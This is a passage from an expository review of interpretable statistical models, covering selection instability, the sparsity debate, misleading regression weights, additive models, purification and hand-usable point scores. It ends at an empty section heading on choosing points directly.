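A more serious objection is that the choice of variables can depend on the sample. Suppose floor area and the number of rooms are so closely related that either one predicts apartment prices about equally well. An analyst who allows only one variable might select floor area in one sample of 400 sales and the number of rooms in another. The two models would give nearly the same predictions, but readers would get different ideas about what buyers pay for. Tibshirani warned that subset selection can be "extremely variable" because it either keeps a variable or drops it, and a small change in the data can reverse the decision.

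The lasso changes more gradually, but its choices can be uncertain too. Tibshirani applied it to eight clinical measurements of men with prostate cancer to predict their level of a protein that doctors use as a marker of the disease. The lasso kept the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, and best subset selection chose the same three variables. Tibshirani then repeated the lasso on 200 artificial datasets made by reshuffling the errors of the original fit. The middle 90% of the coefficient estimates for prostate weight included zero, so the choice of that variable was uncertain even though both methods had made it on the original data.

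A variable missing from the model may therefore still be relevant. The number of rooms can drop out because floor area already carries most of its information. A variable can also drop out because its effect is small compared with the threshold. The coefficients of −0.4 and 0.3 in the example dropped out for this reason, though both effects might be real.

An analyst can measure this instability by repeating the selection on many random resamples of the rows. One measure is the share of resamples in which each variable appears. Another is the average overlap between pairs of selected sets, which is the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. If one resample gives area, age and distance, and another gives rooms, age and distance, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A low score may mean that the method is picking up noise, or only that several variables are good substitutes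 for one another. In both cases, a reader should not treat the selected list as the list of variables that matter.

### The illusion of sparsity

Methods that assume a short model cannot show whether a short model suits the data. To test the assumption, the economists Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a linear model that can be either sparse or dense, where "dense" means that many variables have small coefficients. For each candidate variable, they assume that

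- βⱼ = 0 with probability 1 − q, and
- βⱼ is a random draw from a normal distribution around zero with probability q.

Statisticians call this a "spike-and-slab" prior. The analysis starts with every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the data. It also estimates the spread of the normal distribution. A small spread keeps the coefficients close to zero, which prevents overfitting even if the model includes every variable. Depending on the data, the analysis can favor dropping variables, shrinking their coefficients, or some of each.

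In simulations with 100 candidate variables and 200 observations, the method usually recovered the true share of non-zero coefficients, except when the variables explained very little of the variation in the outcome. A standard version of the lasso did much worse when all 100 variables mattered, because it set many small but real coefficients to zero. Giannone and colleagues then analyzed six well-known economic datasets.

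| Outcome | Candidate variables | Observations | Share of variables that the data favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | All |
| Yearly US stock returns above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Unclear, slightly favoring all |
| Monthly returns of individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
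| Changes in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the murder data clearly favored a sparse model. One variable, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the sampled models, another in about 10%, and the rest much less often. The result for industrial production may be a bigger problem for anyone who wants a short list of variables. The best models used about 30 of the 130 variables, but the data did not identify any particular 30, and no variable was consistently left out. Insisting in advance on a small model would have made the pattern look clearer, which is the "illusion" in the paper's subtitle.

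The researchers also tested predictions on data not used for fitting. Except on the murder data, models limited to five or ten variables generally predicted less well than an average over models of all sizes. Choosing one small model usually gave worse predictions than averaging several, and versions of the lasso rarely predicted better than the average over all sizes. The losses were not always important. For individual stocks, the methods' squared errors were the same to two decimal places.

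All of these models are linear, so the study does not compare interpretable models with black boxes. It does show that a linear model with few variables can be less accurate than one with many. The datasets come from economics, where outcomes are hard to predict and many variables are correlated, so models with few variables may do better in other fields.

*Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) offers an explanation for the dense pattern. In economic theory, outcomes often depend on a few hidden forces, such as productivity, that no single variable measures exactly. Suppose an outcome equals one such force, and each of 100 indicators equals the force plus independent noise with the same variance as the force. The best forecast uses all 100 indicators, even though the outcome depends on only one force. It gives each indicator a weight of 1/101 and has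 an R² of 0.99. A forecast from only five indicators has an R² of 0.83, and any other five would do just as well, so chance decides which five a selection method picks.

### Replies and later tests

Fava and Lopes (2020) made the most direct criticism in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, which re-examined five of the six datasets in response to an earlier version of the study. They argue that the spike-and-slab prior itself pushes the results toward models with many variables, because it does not reliably distinguish a coefficient of zero from a tiny one. In the yearly stock returns, for example, two variables appeared in 46% and 44% of the sampled models, but an economist would probably have dropped both, because their coefficients were close to zero and were positive about as often as negative.

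Fava and Lopes also added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. In the murder data, the model almost always excluded them. In the industrial production data, it included one 12% of the time and the other 21%, not far below the 23% of variables that the best models for those data use. When Fava and Lopes replaced the normal distribution with one that allows more large coefficients, the model selected fewer variables. They still could not identify a distinct pattern of sparsity, so their results weaken the case for dense models more than they support any particular short list of variables.

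The 2021 version of the original study partly answers this criticism. In its simulations, the method recovered the true share of non-zero coefficients even when the coefficients did not follow a normal distribution. But Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the case is difficult when a few important variables are closely correlated with many unimportant ones. A combination of the unimportant variables can then stand in for the important ones, and the model may look dense when the truth is sparse.

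*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) studies models in which many economic series predict one another from their past values. It confirms that assumptions matter, since priors that favor sparsity also gave sparser results after the data were taken into account. In simulations, sparse priors came closest to the truth when the truth was sparse, and dense priors did best when it was dense. A model may not have to be entirely sparse or entirely dense, however. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) reports evidence from several economic datasets for a combination, in which a few variables have their own effects on top of a dense part driven by shared forces.

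### Sparse in which variables?

Sparsity also depends on how the analyst codes the variables. Suppose a city has four districts, and apartments in the west cost 50,000 more than otherwise identical ones elsewhere in the city. A regression treats one district as the baseline and gives each of the others a coefficient. With the north as the baseline, only the west has a non-zero coefficient. With the west as the baseline, the other three districts each have a coefficient of −50,000. The two models make identical predictions, but the first is sparser. Ordinary least squares gives the same predictions with either baseline, but the lasso may not, because it penalizes the second version more heavily.

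Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured the effect of such choices in three published studies. Each study used a lasso-type method to choose among many background variables when estimating the effect of one variable. One study estimated how far the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The original method gave an estimate of 0.55. Changing only which redundant columns were dropped, a choice that does not affect least squares, produced estimates from 0.24 to 0.66.

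Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests of whether a sparse model is adequate. One checks whether the lasso fits the data much worse than least squares, and the other checks whether the two methods disagree by more than sparsity would allow. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies. One of these studies used the state crime data, the only one of the six economic datasets that had given a clearly sparse result. The tests concern estimating a single effect, not prediction, so their results do not strictly contradict that earlier finding, but they make the one case favorable to sparsity less secure.

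Having few variables also does little to make a model interpretable if the variables themselves are obscure. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares sparse and dense models of why some financial assets earn more than others. As the researchers added more nonlinear transformations of the same data, the dense model stopped improving, and the sparse model, which used only a selection of them, eventually overtook it. This is good evidence that sparsity can help accuracy. But each selected transformation may be a complicated function of several original variables. Even with few inputs, such a model would fail Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires every input to have an intuitive meaning.

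## Does a linear or additive form make a model interpretable?

Many people treat "linear" as another word for "interpretable" because a linear model has global linear form. This means that every prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the same weights for every case. In the apartment formula, each extra year of age lowers the predicted price by 800, regardless of the apartment's size or location.

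A weight in a linear model always gives the change in the prediction when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, because that is how the model calculates its prediction. Readers usually also want the weight's sign and size to tell them how the variable matters. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, set two conditions for reading weights this way. The weights should be about the same in another sample from the same source, and variables that measure similar things should get similar weights. A linear model can predict well without meeting either condition.

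### A negative weight on a helpful variable

Suppose an analyst predicts apartment prices from floor area and number of rooms, after standardizing all three. Area and rooms have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Area has a correlation of 0.6 with price, and rooms 0.4. Least squares then gives these coefficients:

area: (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.24 / 0.19 = 1.26

rooms: (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.14 / 0.19 = −0.74

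R² is 1.26 × 0.6 − 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.46, compared with 0.36 for area alone, so adding the number of rooms improves the predictions. Its weight is negative, even though apartments with more rooms tend to sell for more.

These facts are consistent. An apartment whose number of rooms is one standard deviation above average is typically 0.9 standard deviations above average in area, so its predicted price is 1.26 × 0.9 − 0.74, or about 0.4 above average. It also helps to rewrite the model:

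1.26 × area − 0.74 × rooms = 0.26 × (area + rooms) + 1.00 × (area − rooms)

The first part measures overall size, and the second measures whether the apartment has large rooms for its size. Buyers in this example pay for space and pay extra for large rooms, a sensible pattern that few people would see by reading the two weights one at a time.

The weaker of two positive predictors gets a negative weight whenever the correlation between them exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the outcome, here 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses this rule, which it credits to Friedman and Wall, to explain a puzzling result for one of its language models. The coefficient of frequency was probably negative when frequency was the only predictor, but it leaned positive, though not clearly different from zero, once the regression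 also included predictability.

A variable can get a large weight even when it has no relationship with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two inputs, where one is the signal plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1, and a reader might conclude that both inputs are equally informative. Statisticians call the second input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to judge whether a patient's reading is high.

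According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Haufe and colleagues recommend reporting the covariance between each input and the model's output instead of the weights. This covariance is zero for a pure suppressor. In the apartment example, it is 0.6 for area and 0.4 for rooms, the same as the original correlations. Unlike the weights, which describe how the model uses a variable, the covariances describe how the variable moves with the predictions. They are easier to relate to the housing market, but nobody could calculate a prediction from them.

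### Similar variables with opposite weights

The negative weight on rooms is not an accident of a small sample. With 400 sales, its standard error would be about 0.08, so another sample would almost certainly give a negative weight too. Correlation between inputs does make weights less certain, however. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² measures how well the other inputs predict a given input. For area and rooms, R² is 0.81, so the VIF is 5.3, and the variance of each weight is 5.3 times what it would be if the two inputs were uncorrelated. By a common rule of thumb, a VIF above 10 is severe.

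Sharma and colleagues found far larger VIFs in data on 21,263 superconductors. Their linear model predicts the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance, using 81 variables that summarize its chemical elements. One of the variables with the largest weights, an average of the elements' atomic radii, had a VIF of around 10,000. When they fitted the model to 500 random resamples of 810 materials each, many weights varied by at least as much as their average size.

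Making the resamples 20 times as large met the first of the two conditions but not the second. The weights became much steadier, and the model predicted new materials about as well as those it was fitted to, with an R² of 0.74 in both cases. But the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, which are nearly the same quantity, still had weights of opposite sign, even though their correlations with the outcome have the same sign.

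Ridge regression removed most of these reversals. In the apartment example, adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error changes the weights from 1.26 and −0.74 to 0.75 and −0.25. Raising the multiplier above 0.35 makes the weight on rooms positive. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with the size of the penalty while accuracy hardly changes, so an analyst cannot use accuracy alone to decide which pattern to believe.

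### Holding the other variables fixed

Textbooks usually describe a coefficient as the change in the prediction when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) objects that this is unrealistic when the variables move together. In the example, it would mean adding rooms without adding floor area. If the variables follow a normal distribution, only about 1% of apartments with average floor area have at least one standard deviation more rooms than average. The weight of −0.74 therefore describes a comparison that is rare among real apartments. Holding the other variables fixed can even be impossible, as when a model includes both a variable and its square.

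*On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) goes further and accepts the usual reading only when the predictors are independent. That is too strict, because a coefficient has an exact meaning even when they are correlated. If the analyst predicts the number of rooms from area, subtracts that prediction from the actual number, and regresses price on the difference alone, the slope is −0.74. The coefficient therefore describes the difference in price associated with having one more room than is usual for a home of that area. But a reader still needs to know which other variables are in the model to understand any one coefficient.

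A coefficient in a predictive model is also not a causal effect. Suppose a seller reads the weight of −0.74 and removes a wall, hoping that fewer rooms will raise the price. The weight came from comparing different apartments, and those with many small rooms may mostly be in buildings with poor heating, which the data do not record. If so, part of the negative weight reflects poor heating, which removing a wall will not fix.

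A simulation in Freakonometrics' *The myth of interpretability of econometric models* shows how easily such stories arise. It creates 100,000 drivers whose accidents depend on a hidden risk factor. Age and how far south a driver lives are both slightly noisy measures of that factor. In a model with age alone, the coefficient is 0.98, which suggests that old drivers have more accidents. A model with location alone fits equally well and also has a coefficient of 0.98, which suggests that southern roads are dangerous. With both variables in the model, each coefficient is 0.49. The post calls this interpretation strange, and it is strange as an explanation of accidents, but it makes sense for prediction because averaging two noisy measures of the same thing cancels some of the noise.

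### Curves instead of weights

A linear model also has to treat every extra year of age alike, so it misses the premium for historic buildings. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the average outcome for cases with inputs x₁ to xₚ, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve for one variable. The curve for age could fall for 80 years and then rise. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The function g adapts the formula to the type of outcome. It leaves an average price unchanged and converts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

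Because of that conversion, equal steps on a curve can change the probability by different amounts. One extra point raises a 10% risk to about 23% but a 50% risk to 73%. The same holds for logistic regression, whose weights are constant only on the log-odds scale.

Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. One such GAM is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software in *InterpretML*. The EBM builds its curves from small decision trees in five steps.

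1. The software divides the range of each variable into bins and starts from a constant prediction, such as the average price.
2. It grows a shallow tree that predicts the current errors from the first variable alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve. If apartments of 60 to 80 square meters sell for 20,000 more than the starting prediction and the fraction is 1%, this part of the curve rises by 200.
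3. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the next variable. After the last variable it returns to the first, often for thousands of rounds.
4. It then ranks all pairs of variables by how much they could reduce the remaining errors, keeps a few of the best, and fits a term for each pair in the same gradual way.
5. It adds up all the trees for each variable or pair, which gives one lookup table per term. To make a prediction, it looks up one number in each table and sums them.

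Ordinary gradient boosting lets each tree use whichever variables reduce the error most, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains. If two variables are nearly identical, one of them could get all the credit by chance. An EBM instead takes tiny steps on each variable in turn, which divides the credit between them and makes the order of the variables almost irrelevant. Signs can still be reversed. In the apartment example, if the true relationships are straight lines, the best-fitting additive model still has a downward-sloping curve for rooms, and long training brings the EBM closer to that model.

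An EBM also keeps a term for every variable, including useless ones. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) notes that a model with hundreds or thousands of terms is much less transparent, and proposes removing some terms after fitting.

The choice of pairs matters too. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) search a tabular foundation model for the combinations of variables that most affect its predictions, and give those to an EBM. On 79 small datasets, the resulting EBMs ranked higher on average than EBMs with pairs from the standard method. Some of the combinations involve three variables, though, which a flat heat map cannot show.

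### Dividing credit between single variables and pairs

Once a model has pair terms, there are many ways to write it down. Suppose an apartment sells for 40,000 more if it has both an elevator and a balcony, and neither adds anything without the other. All three rows of this table describe that model:

| Constant | Elevator | Balcony | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +40,000 with both |
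| 0 | +40,000 with one | +40,000 with one | −40,000 with either or both |
| 10,000 | +10,000 with, −10,000 without | +10,000 with, −10,000 without | +10,000 with both or neither, −10,000 with only one |

A reader would conclude from the first row that a balcony has no value of its own, and from the second that it is worth 40,000 and that the two features partly cancel out. Both rows give the same predictions in every case. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that software can therefore produce contradictory descriptions of the same function.

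Their solution is the functional ANOVA, a standard decomposition that assigns as much of the prediction as possible to single variables. It requires every pair term to average zero along each row and column of its table. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the curve of the variable that defines the row. It does the same with the columns and repeats until all these averages are zero. Finally, it centers each curve on zero and adds the amount it subtracted to the constant. If all four combinations of elevator and balcony are equally common, applying this procedure to the first row above gives the third row.

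If 80% of apartments had elevators, regardless of whether they had a balcony, the gap between having a balcony and not having one would grow from 20,000 to 32,000, because more apartments with balconies would also have elevators. The model's prediction for any given apartment would stay the same. A "main effect" in such a model therefore depends on both the model and the population, and an analyst should say which population they used.

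The effect on real models can be large. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, letting each tree use two variables. The heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification corrected it. Before purification, many single-variable effects in models of re-offending had the opposite sign to those in other additive models. EBMs need less correction because they fit single variables first, but purification still noticeably changed the curve for a blood test of kidney function in an EBM trained on data from intensive-care patients.

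### What the pneumonia curves revealed

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a pneumonia case that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

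Another method in the project learned if-then rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, a pattern that arose because asthma patients had received intensive care. The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but had no way to find out what else might be wrong with the networks, so they decided to use logistic regression. The logistic regression model also had the asthma error, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

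Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pair terms to one of the original datasets. The model had 46 single-variable terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and a random forest. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the first project had not noticed these two effects, which may have the same explanation as the asthma effect.

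The curve for heart rate showed no difference in risk between rates of 40 and 120, and the researchers found that the data had no patients with a recorded rate in that range. About 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant their heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it. The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but say they cannot distinguish real effects from overfitting or from correlation with other variables.

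The asthma error is weak evidence for curves, because asthma is a yes-or-no variable and a single weight in a logistic regression shows the error just as well. The heart rate and age curves are better evidence, because a straight line would have hidden both patterns. In every case, readers also needed outside knowledge. It was as easy to see in the model that asthma lowered predicted risk as that cancer raised it, but only someone who knew about the disease could tell which effect to doubt.

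Such a model is easy to edit, but choosing the right edit is difficult. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients without it, although patients with asthma are at much higher risk without intensive care. The data contain little information about asthma patients who went untreated, so a doctor has to supply the correct value for the term. Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original version correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens to patients under the care they usually receive.

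### Simpler shapes

An additive form does not guarantee that each part is easy to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pair terms in EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours and sharp local changes that nobody can compare them with expert knowledge. Koike's bivariate additive model allows only one shape, a smooth hill or valley over two variables. A few numbers define it, including its center, its height and how far it extends in each direction. The software chooses which variables to pair during training.

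In one example, a model with three such shapes predicts who survived the Titanic. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the shapes contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total of about −1.92 corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. With 15 shapes, the method had a root mean squared error of 66 on bicycle rentals, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with pairs. On California house prices, it was slightly less accurate than even the EBM without pairs.

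Each hill is easier to describe than an irregular heat map, but the same variable can appear in several hills, so a reader who wants to know the effect of age has to combine them. A hill also mixes the separate effects of its two variables with their interaction, which is the ambiguity that purification is meant to remove. Training is also sensitive to its random starting point, and Koike runs it ten times and keeps the version that fits best. Another run could produce different hills with similar accuracy.

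### Weights that differ from case to case

Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. The curves behind those terms are the same for every patient, so this is a way of reading a global model one case at a time. In a model with local linear form, the weights differ from case to case.

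Local linearity is a much weaker property. Suppose the price of an apartment depends only on its age, as follows:

price = 200,000 + 50 × (age − 60)²

The price of an apartment falls by about 4,000 a year when it is around 20 years old and rises by 4,000 a year when it is around 100. Each weight is accurate for small changes in age. But applying the first weight over the whole 80 years implies that a 100-year-old apartment is worth 320,000 less than a 20-year-old one, when the two prices are equal. Almost any smooth function, including the one inside a neural network, is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so having a linear rule for each case does not make a model simple.

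*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) combines global and local weights. A tabular foundation model first predicts the outcome for every training row, and the method fits one shared linear model to those predictions. For each new case, the method finds the 400 training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to that of the new case, and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows. Adding the two sets of weights gives the linear rule for that case. Because this rule produces the prediction, its weights accurately describe the final calculation, which a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe.

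On four collections of datasets, this method's average accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points of the foundation model's. Most of its accuracy gain over an ordinary linear model comes from the weights that vary from case to case. In a test on ten datasets, the shared weights alone classified 76.1% of cases correctly, and the combined weights 89.9%. Local weights alone did about as well, at 90.2%, but they were all zero for about a third of the cases, which left the reader with no explanation for those cases.

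Eisenberg and colleagues state that the weights do not show how a variable affected the choice of similar rows or the fitting of the weights. A variable with a weight of zero can therefore still change the prediction by changing which rows count as neighbors. A seller also cannot use her apartment's weights to work out the price of a larger apartment, because the larger apartment would have its own neighbors and weights. A small change in one input can also replace some of the neighbors and change the explanation abruptly.

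Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, weight past cases instead of variables. They replace the last stage of a tabular foundation model with a kernel, a formula that turns similarity into a weight, so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. If three earlier apartments have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two sold within a month, the predicted chance of a quick sale is 0.8. An appraiser prices a home from comparable sales in much the same way, and could reject a comparison that makes no sense.

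Miftachov and colleagues report accuracy on par with existing tabular foundation models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found less favorable results on 69 datasets. Two versions of the kernel method averaged about 83%, compared with 87% for the leading foundation model, although these tests used at most 1,600 training rows. The similarities come from the foundation model's internal representation of each row, which has 512 unnamed dimensions. A reader can see which apartments the model treated as similar, but not why, and does not learn how floor area generally affects the price.

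The main drawback of varying weights is that nobody can check or correct the model in one place. An analyst can confirm that extra floor area never lowers the predicted price by reading one weight in a linear model or one curve in a GAM without pair terms. With the local method, the analyst would have to examine a separate rule for every possible apartment. The pneumonia error would be harder to fix for the same reason. A hospital could set the asthma weight to zero in every patient's rule, but the foundation model would still use asthma to select similar earlier patients, and each rule would still approximate predictions in which asthma lowers the risk.

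## Can a model be simple enough to use by hand?

Doctors and judges who need to apply a model from memory or from a card often use scoring systems, which give each feature of a case a small whole number of points. According to *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), this format suits mental arithmetic because people add small whole numbers more easily than large numbers or fractions.

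The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk, reproduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), is a typical example of a model that can be used by hand. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75 years old, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes and an earlier stroke scores 4, which a table converts to a risk of 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the variables and the points. Psychologists found decades ago that round numbers like these often predict nearly as well as weights that software has fitted to data.

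### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the ones that predict best in the data, as in ordinary regression. In an "improper" model, the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal. Dawes compared the two kinds, along with human judges, in five studies:

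- Clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic.
- Two groups of students, one in Illinois and one in Oregon, predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from ten variables.
- An admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants whom the faculty rated again years later. The models used three variables: an entrance-exam score, college grades and the selectivity of the college.
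- In an artificial task, people estimated the value of ellipses, which the experimenters had set by a formula based on size, shape and grayness.

The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Dawes standardized the variables and fixed the sign of every weight in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. The column for random weights shows the average for 10,000 models.

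| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. They also beat regression on the grades and the faculty ratings, but did clearly worse than regression on the psychiatric diagnoses. The two rows for grades cover the same 90 students, so they count as one result, which gives equal weights two wins and one loss against regression.

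The results are close partly because moderate changes in the weights hardly change the predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated standardized variables, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because a model with weights near the best ones performs almost as well as the best model.

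The other reason is that regression estimates its weights, and equal weights have no estimation error. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before it predicts new cases better than equal weights. The data on grades had nine students per variable and the psychiatric data had 78 patients per variable, which fits the pattern in the table.

However, equal weights need the right signs. In the earlier apartment example, the best weight on the number of rooms was −0.74, although most people would expect extra rooms to raise the price. Equal positive weights on floor area and rooms would give an R² of 0.26, which is lower than the 0.36 from floor area alone and the 0.46 from least squares.

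Correlations are also of little use for checking whether a model's probabilities are right. Dawes thought them suitable for problems such as admissions, where a school only has to pick the best applicants. But a doctor who treats patients when their predicted risk exceeds 10% needs those predictions to be accurate as well as ranked correctly.

### Select, regress and round

A modern version of this approach uses data to choose the variables and some of the weights. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure that an analyst can carry out with free software. The analyst first turns numerical variables into categories, such as low, medium and high, and picks a maximum number of variables, k, and a maximum number of points, M.

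1. Select: starting with no variables, the software repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, until it has k.
2. Regress: it fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to those variables, which gives a coefficient βⱼ for each.
3. Round: it rescales the coefficients so that the largest is M or −M, and rounds each to the nearest whole number:

pointsⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / max |βᵢ|)

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on 21 public datasets, leaving out tasks such as image recognition that people could not plausibly learn from the given variables. With at most five variables and points from −3 to 3, the rules had an average cross-validated AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression on all the variables. Random forests reached 0.92. Rounding lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

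To explain why the loss is so small, they treat simplification as random noise added to the score from a full logistic regression. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each outcome group, and both follow a normal distribution, then

AUC of the rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average γ in the 21 datasets was 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to 0.88. The formula explains why simple rules stay close to logistic regression, but not how either compares with a random forest. On one dataset of chess endgames, all the linear models did badly.

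Simplifying the model degraded individual probabilities more than rankings. The predicted risks from the five-variable rules differed from those of a full lasso model by about 6 percentage points on average.

### A bail rule with two variables

Jung and colleagues also built a rule for judges who decide whether a defendant should await trial at home or post bail. In the jurisdiction they studied, the only legal ground for requiring bail was the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Their data covered 165,000 cases of non-violent offenses. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and about 13% of all defendants later missed a court date.

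The first version of the rule used five variables, including unstable housing and the type of defense lawyer. After talking to prosecutors, the researchers kept only two that people generally accept as fair grounds for the decision:

| Age | Points | Missed court dates in the past | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

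The judge releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and is released, but a 25-year-old with the same record scores 4 and has to post bail. The researchers estimate that this rule would release 79% of defendants without bail, reducing the number who face bail by a third, and that the share who miss a court date would fall slightly, from 13.3% to 13.0%. Random forests using all 64 available variables did almost no better.

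Part of this result is a model's estimate, because nobody knows whether defendants who had to post bail would have appeared if judges had released them without it. Judges may also have noticed things that the records omit. Jung and colleagues recalculated the results assuming an unrecorded trait that tripled a defendant's odds of release and either tripled the odds of missing court or cut them to a third. The estimates typically changed by at most about one percentage point. Much of the rule's advantage seems to come from consistency, since some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges can override such a rule, which may bring back some of the inconsistency.

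### When rounding is harmless and when it does damage

Suppose a logistic regression has four yes-or-no features with coefficients of 0.82, 0.41, −0.39 and 1.18, and an intercept of −2. Dividing everything by 0.4 and rounding gives 2, 1, −1 and 3 points, with an intercept of −5. A patient with the first, second and fourth features scores 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. To get the risk, subtract 5, multiply by 0.4 and convert from log odds:

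rounded: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.40)) = 59.9%

unrounded: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.41)) = 60.1%

The rounding works well because all four coefficients happen to be close to multiples of 0.4. If the analyst rounds them without dividing first, they become 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the same patient's risk comes out as 50%. A patient with only the second feature and one with only the third would both have a risk of 11.9%, although the original model gives them 16.9% and 8.4%.

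Dividing the coefficients before rounding doesn't always help. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 3.0, four others have 0.25 each, and the largest allowed score is 5. Each point is then worth 0.6, so the four small coefficients become 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.42 points and round to zero. For a patient with all four features, the rounded model's log odds are 1.0 too low, so it understates the odds by a factor of 2.7. Giving one point to two of the four features and none to the others would be better, because it would add 1.2 to this patient's log odds instead of 0. A method that rounds each coefficient separately cannot find that solution.

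### Choosing the points directly

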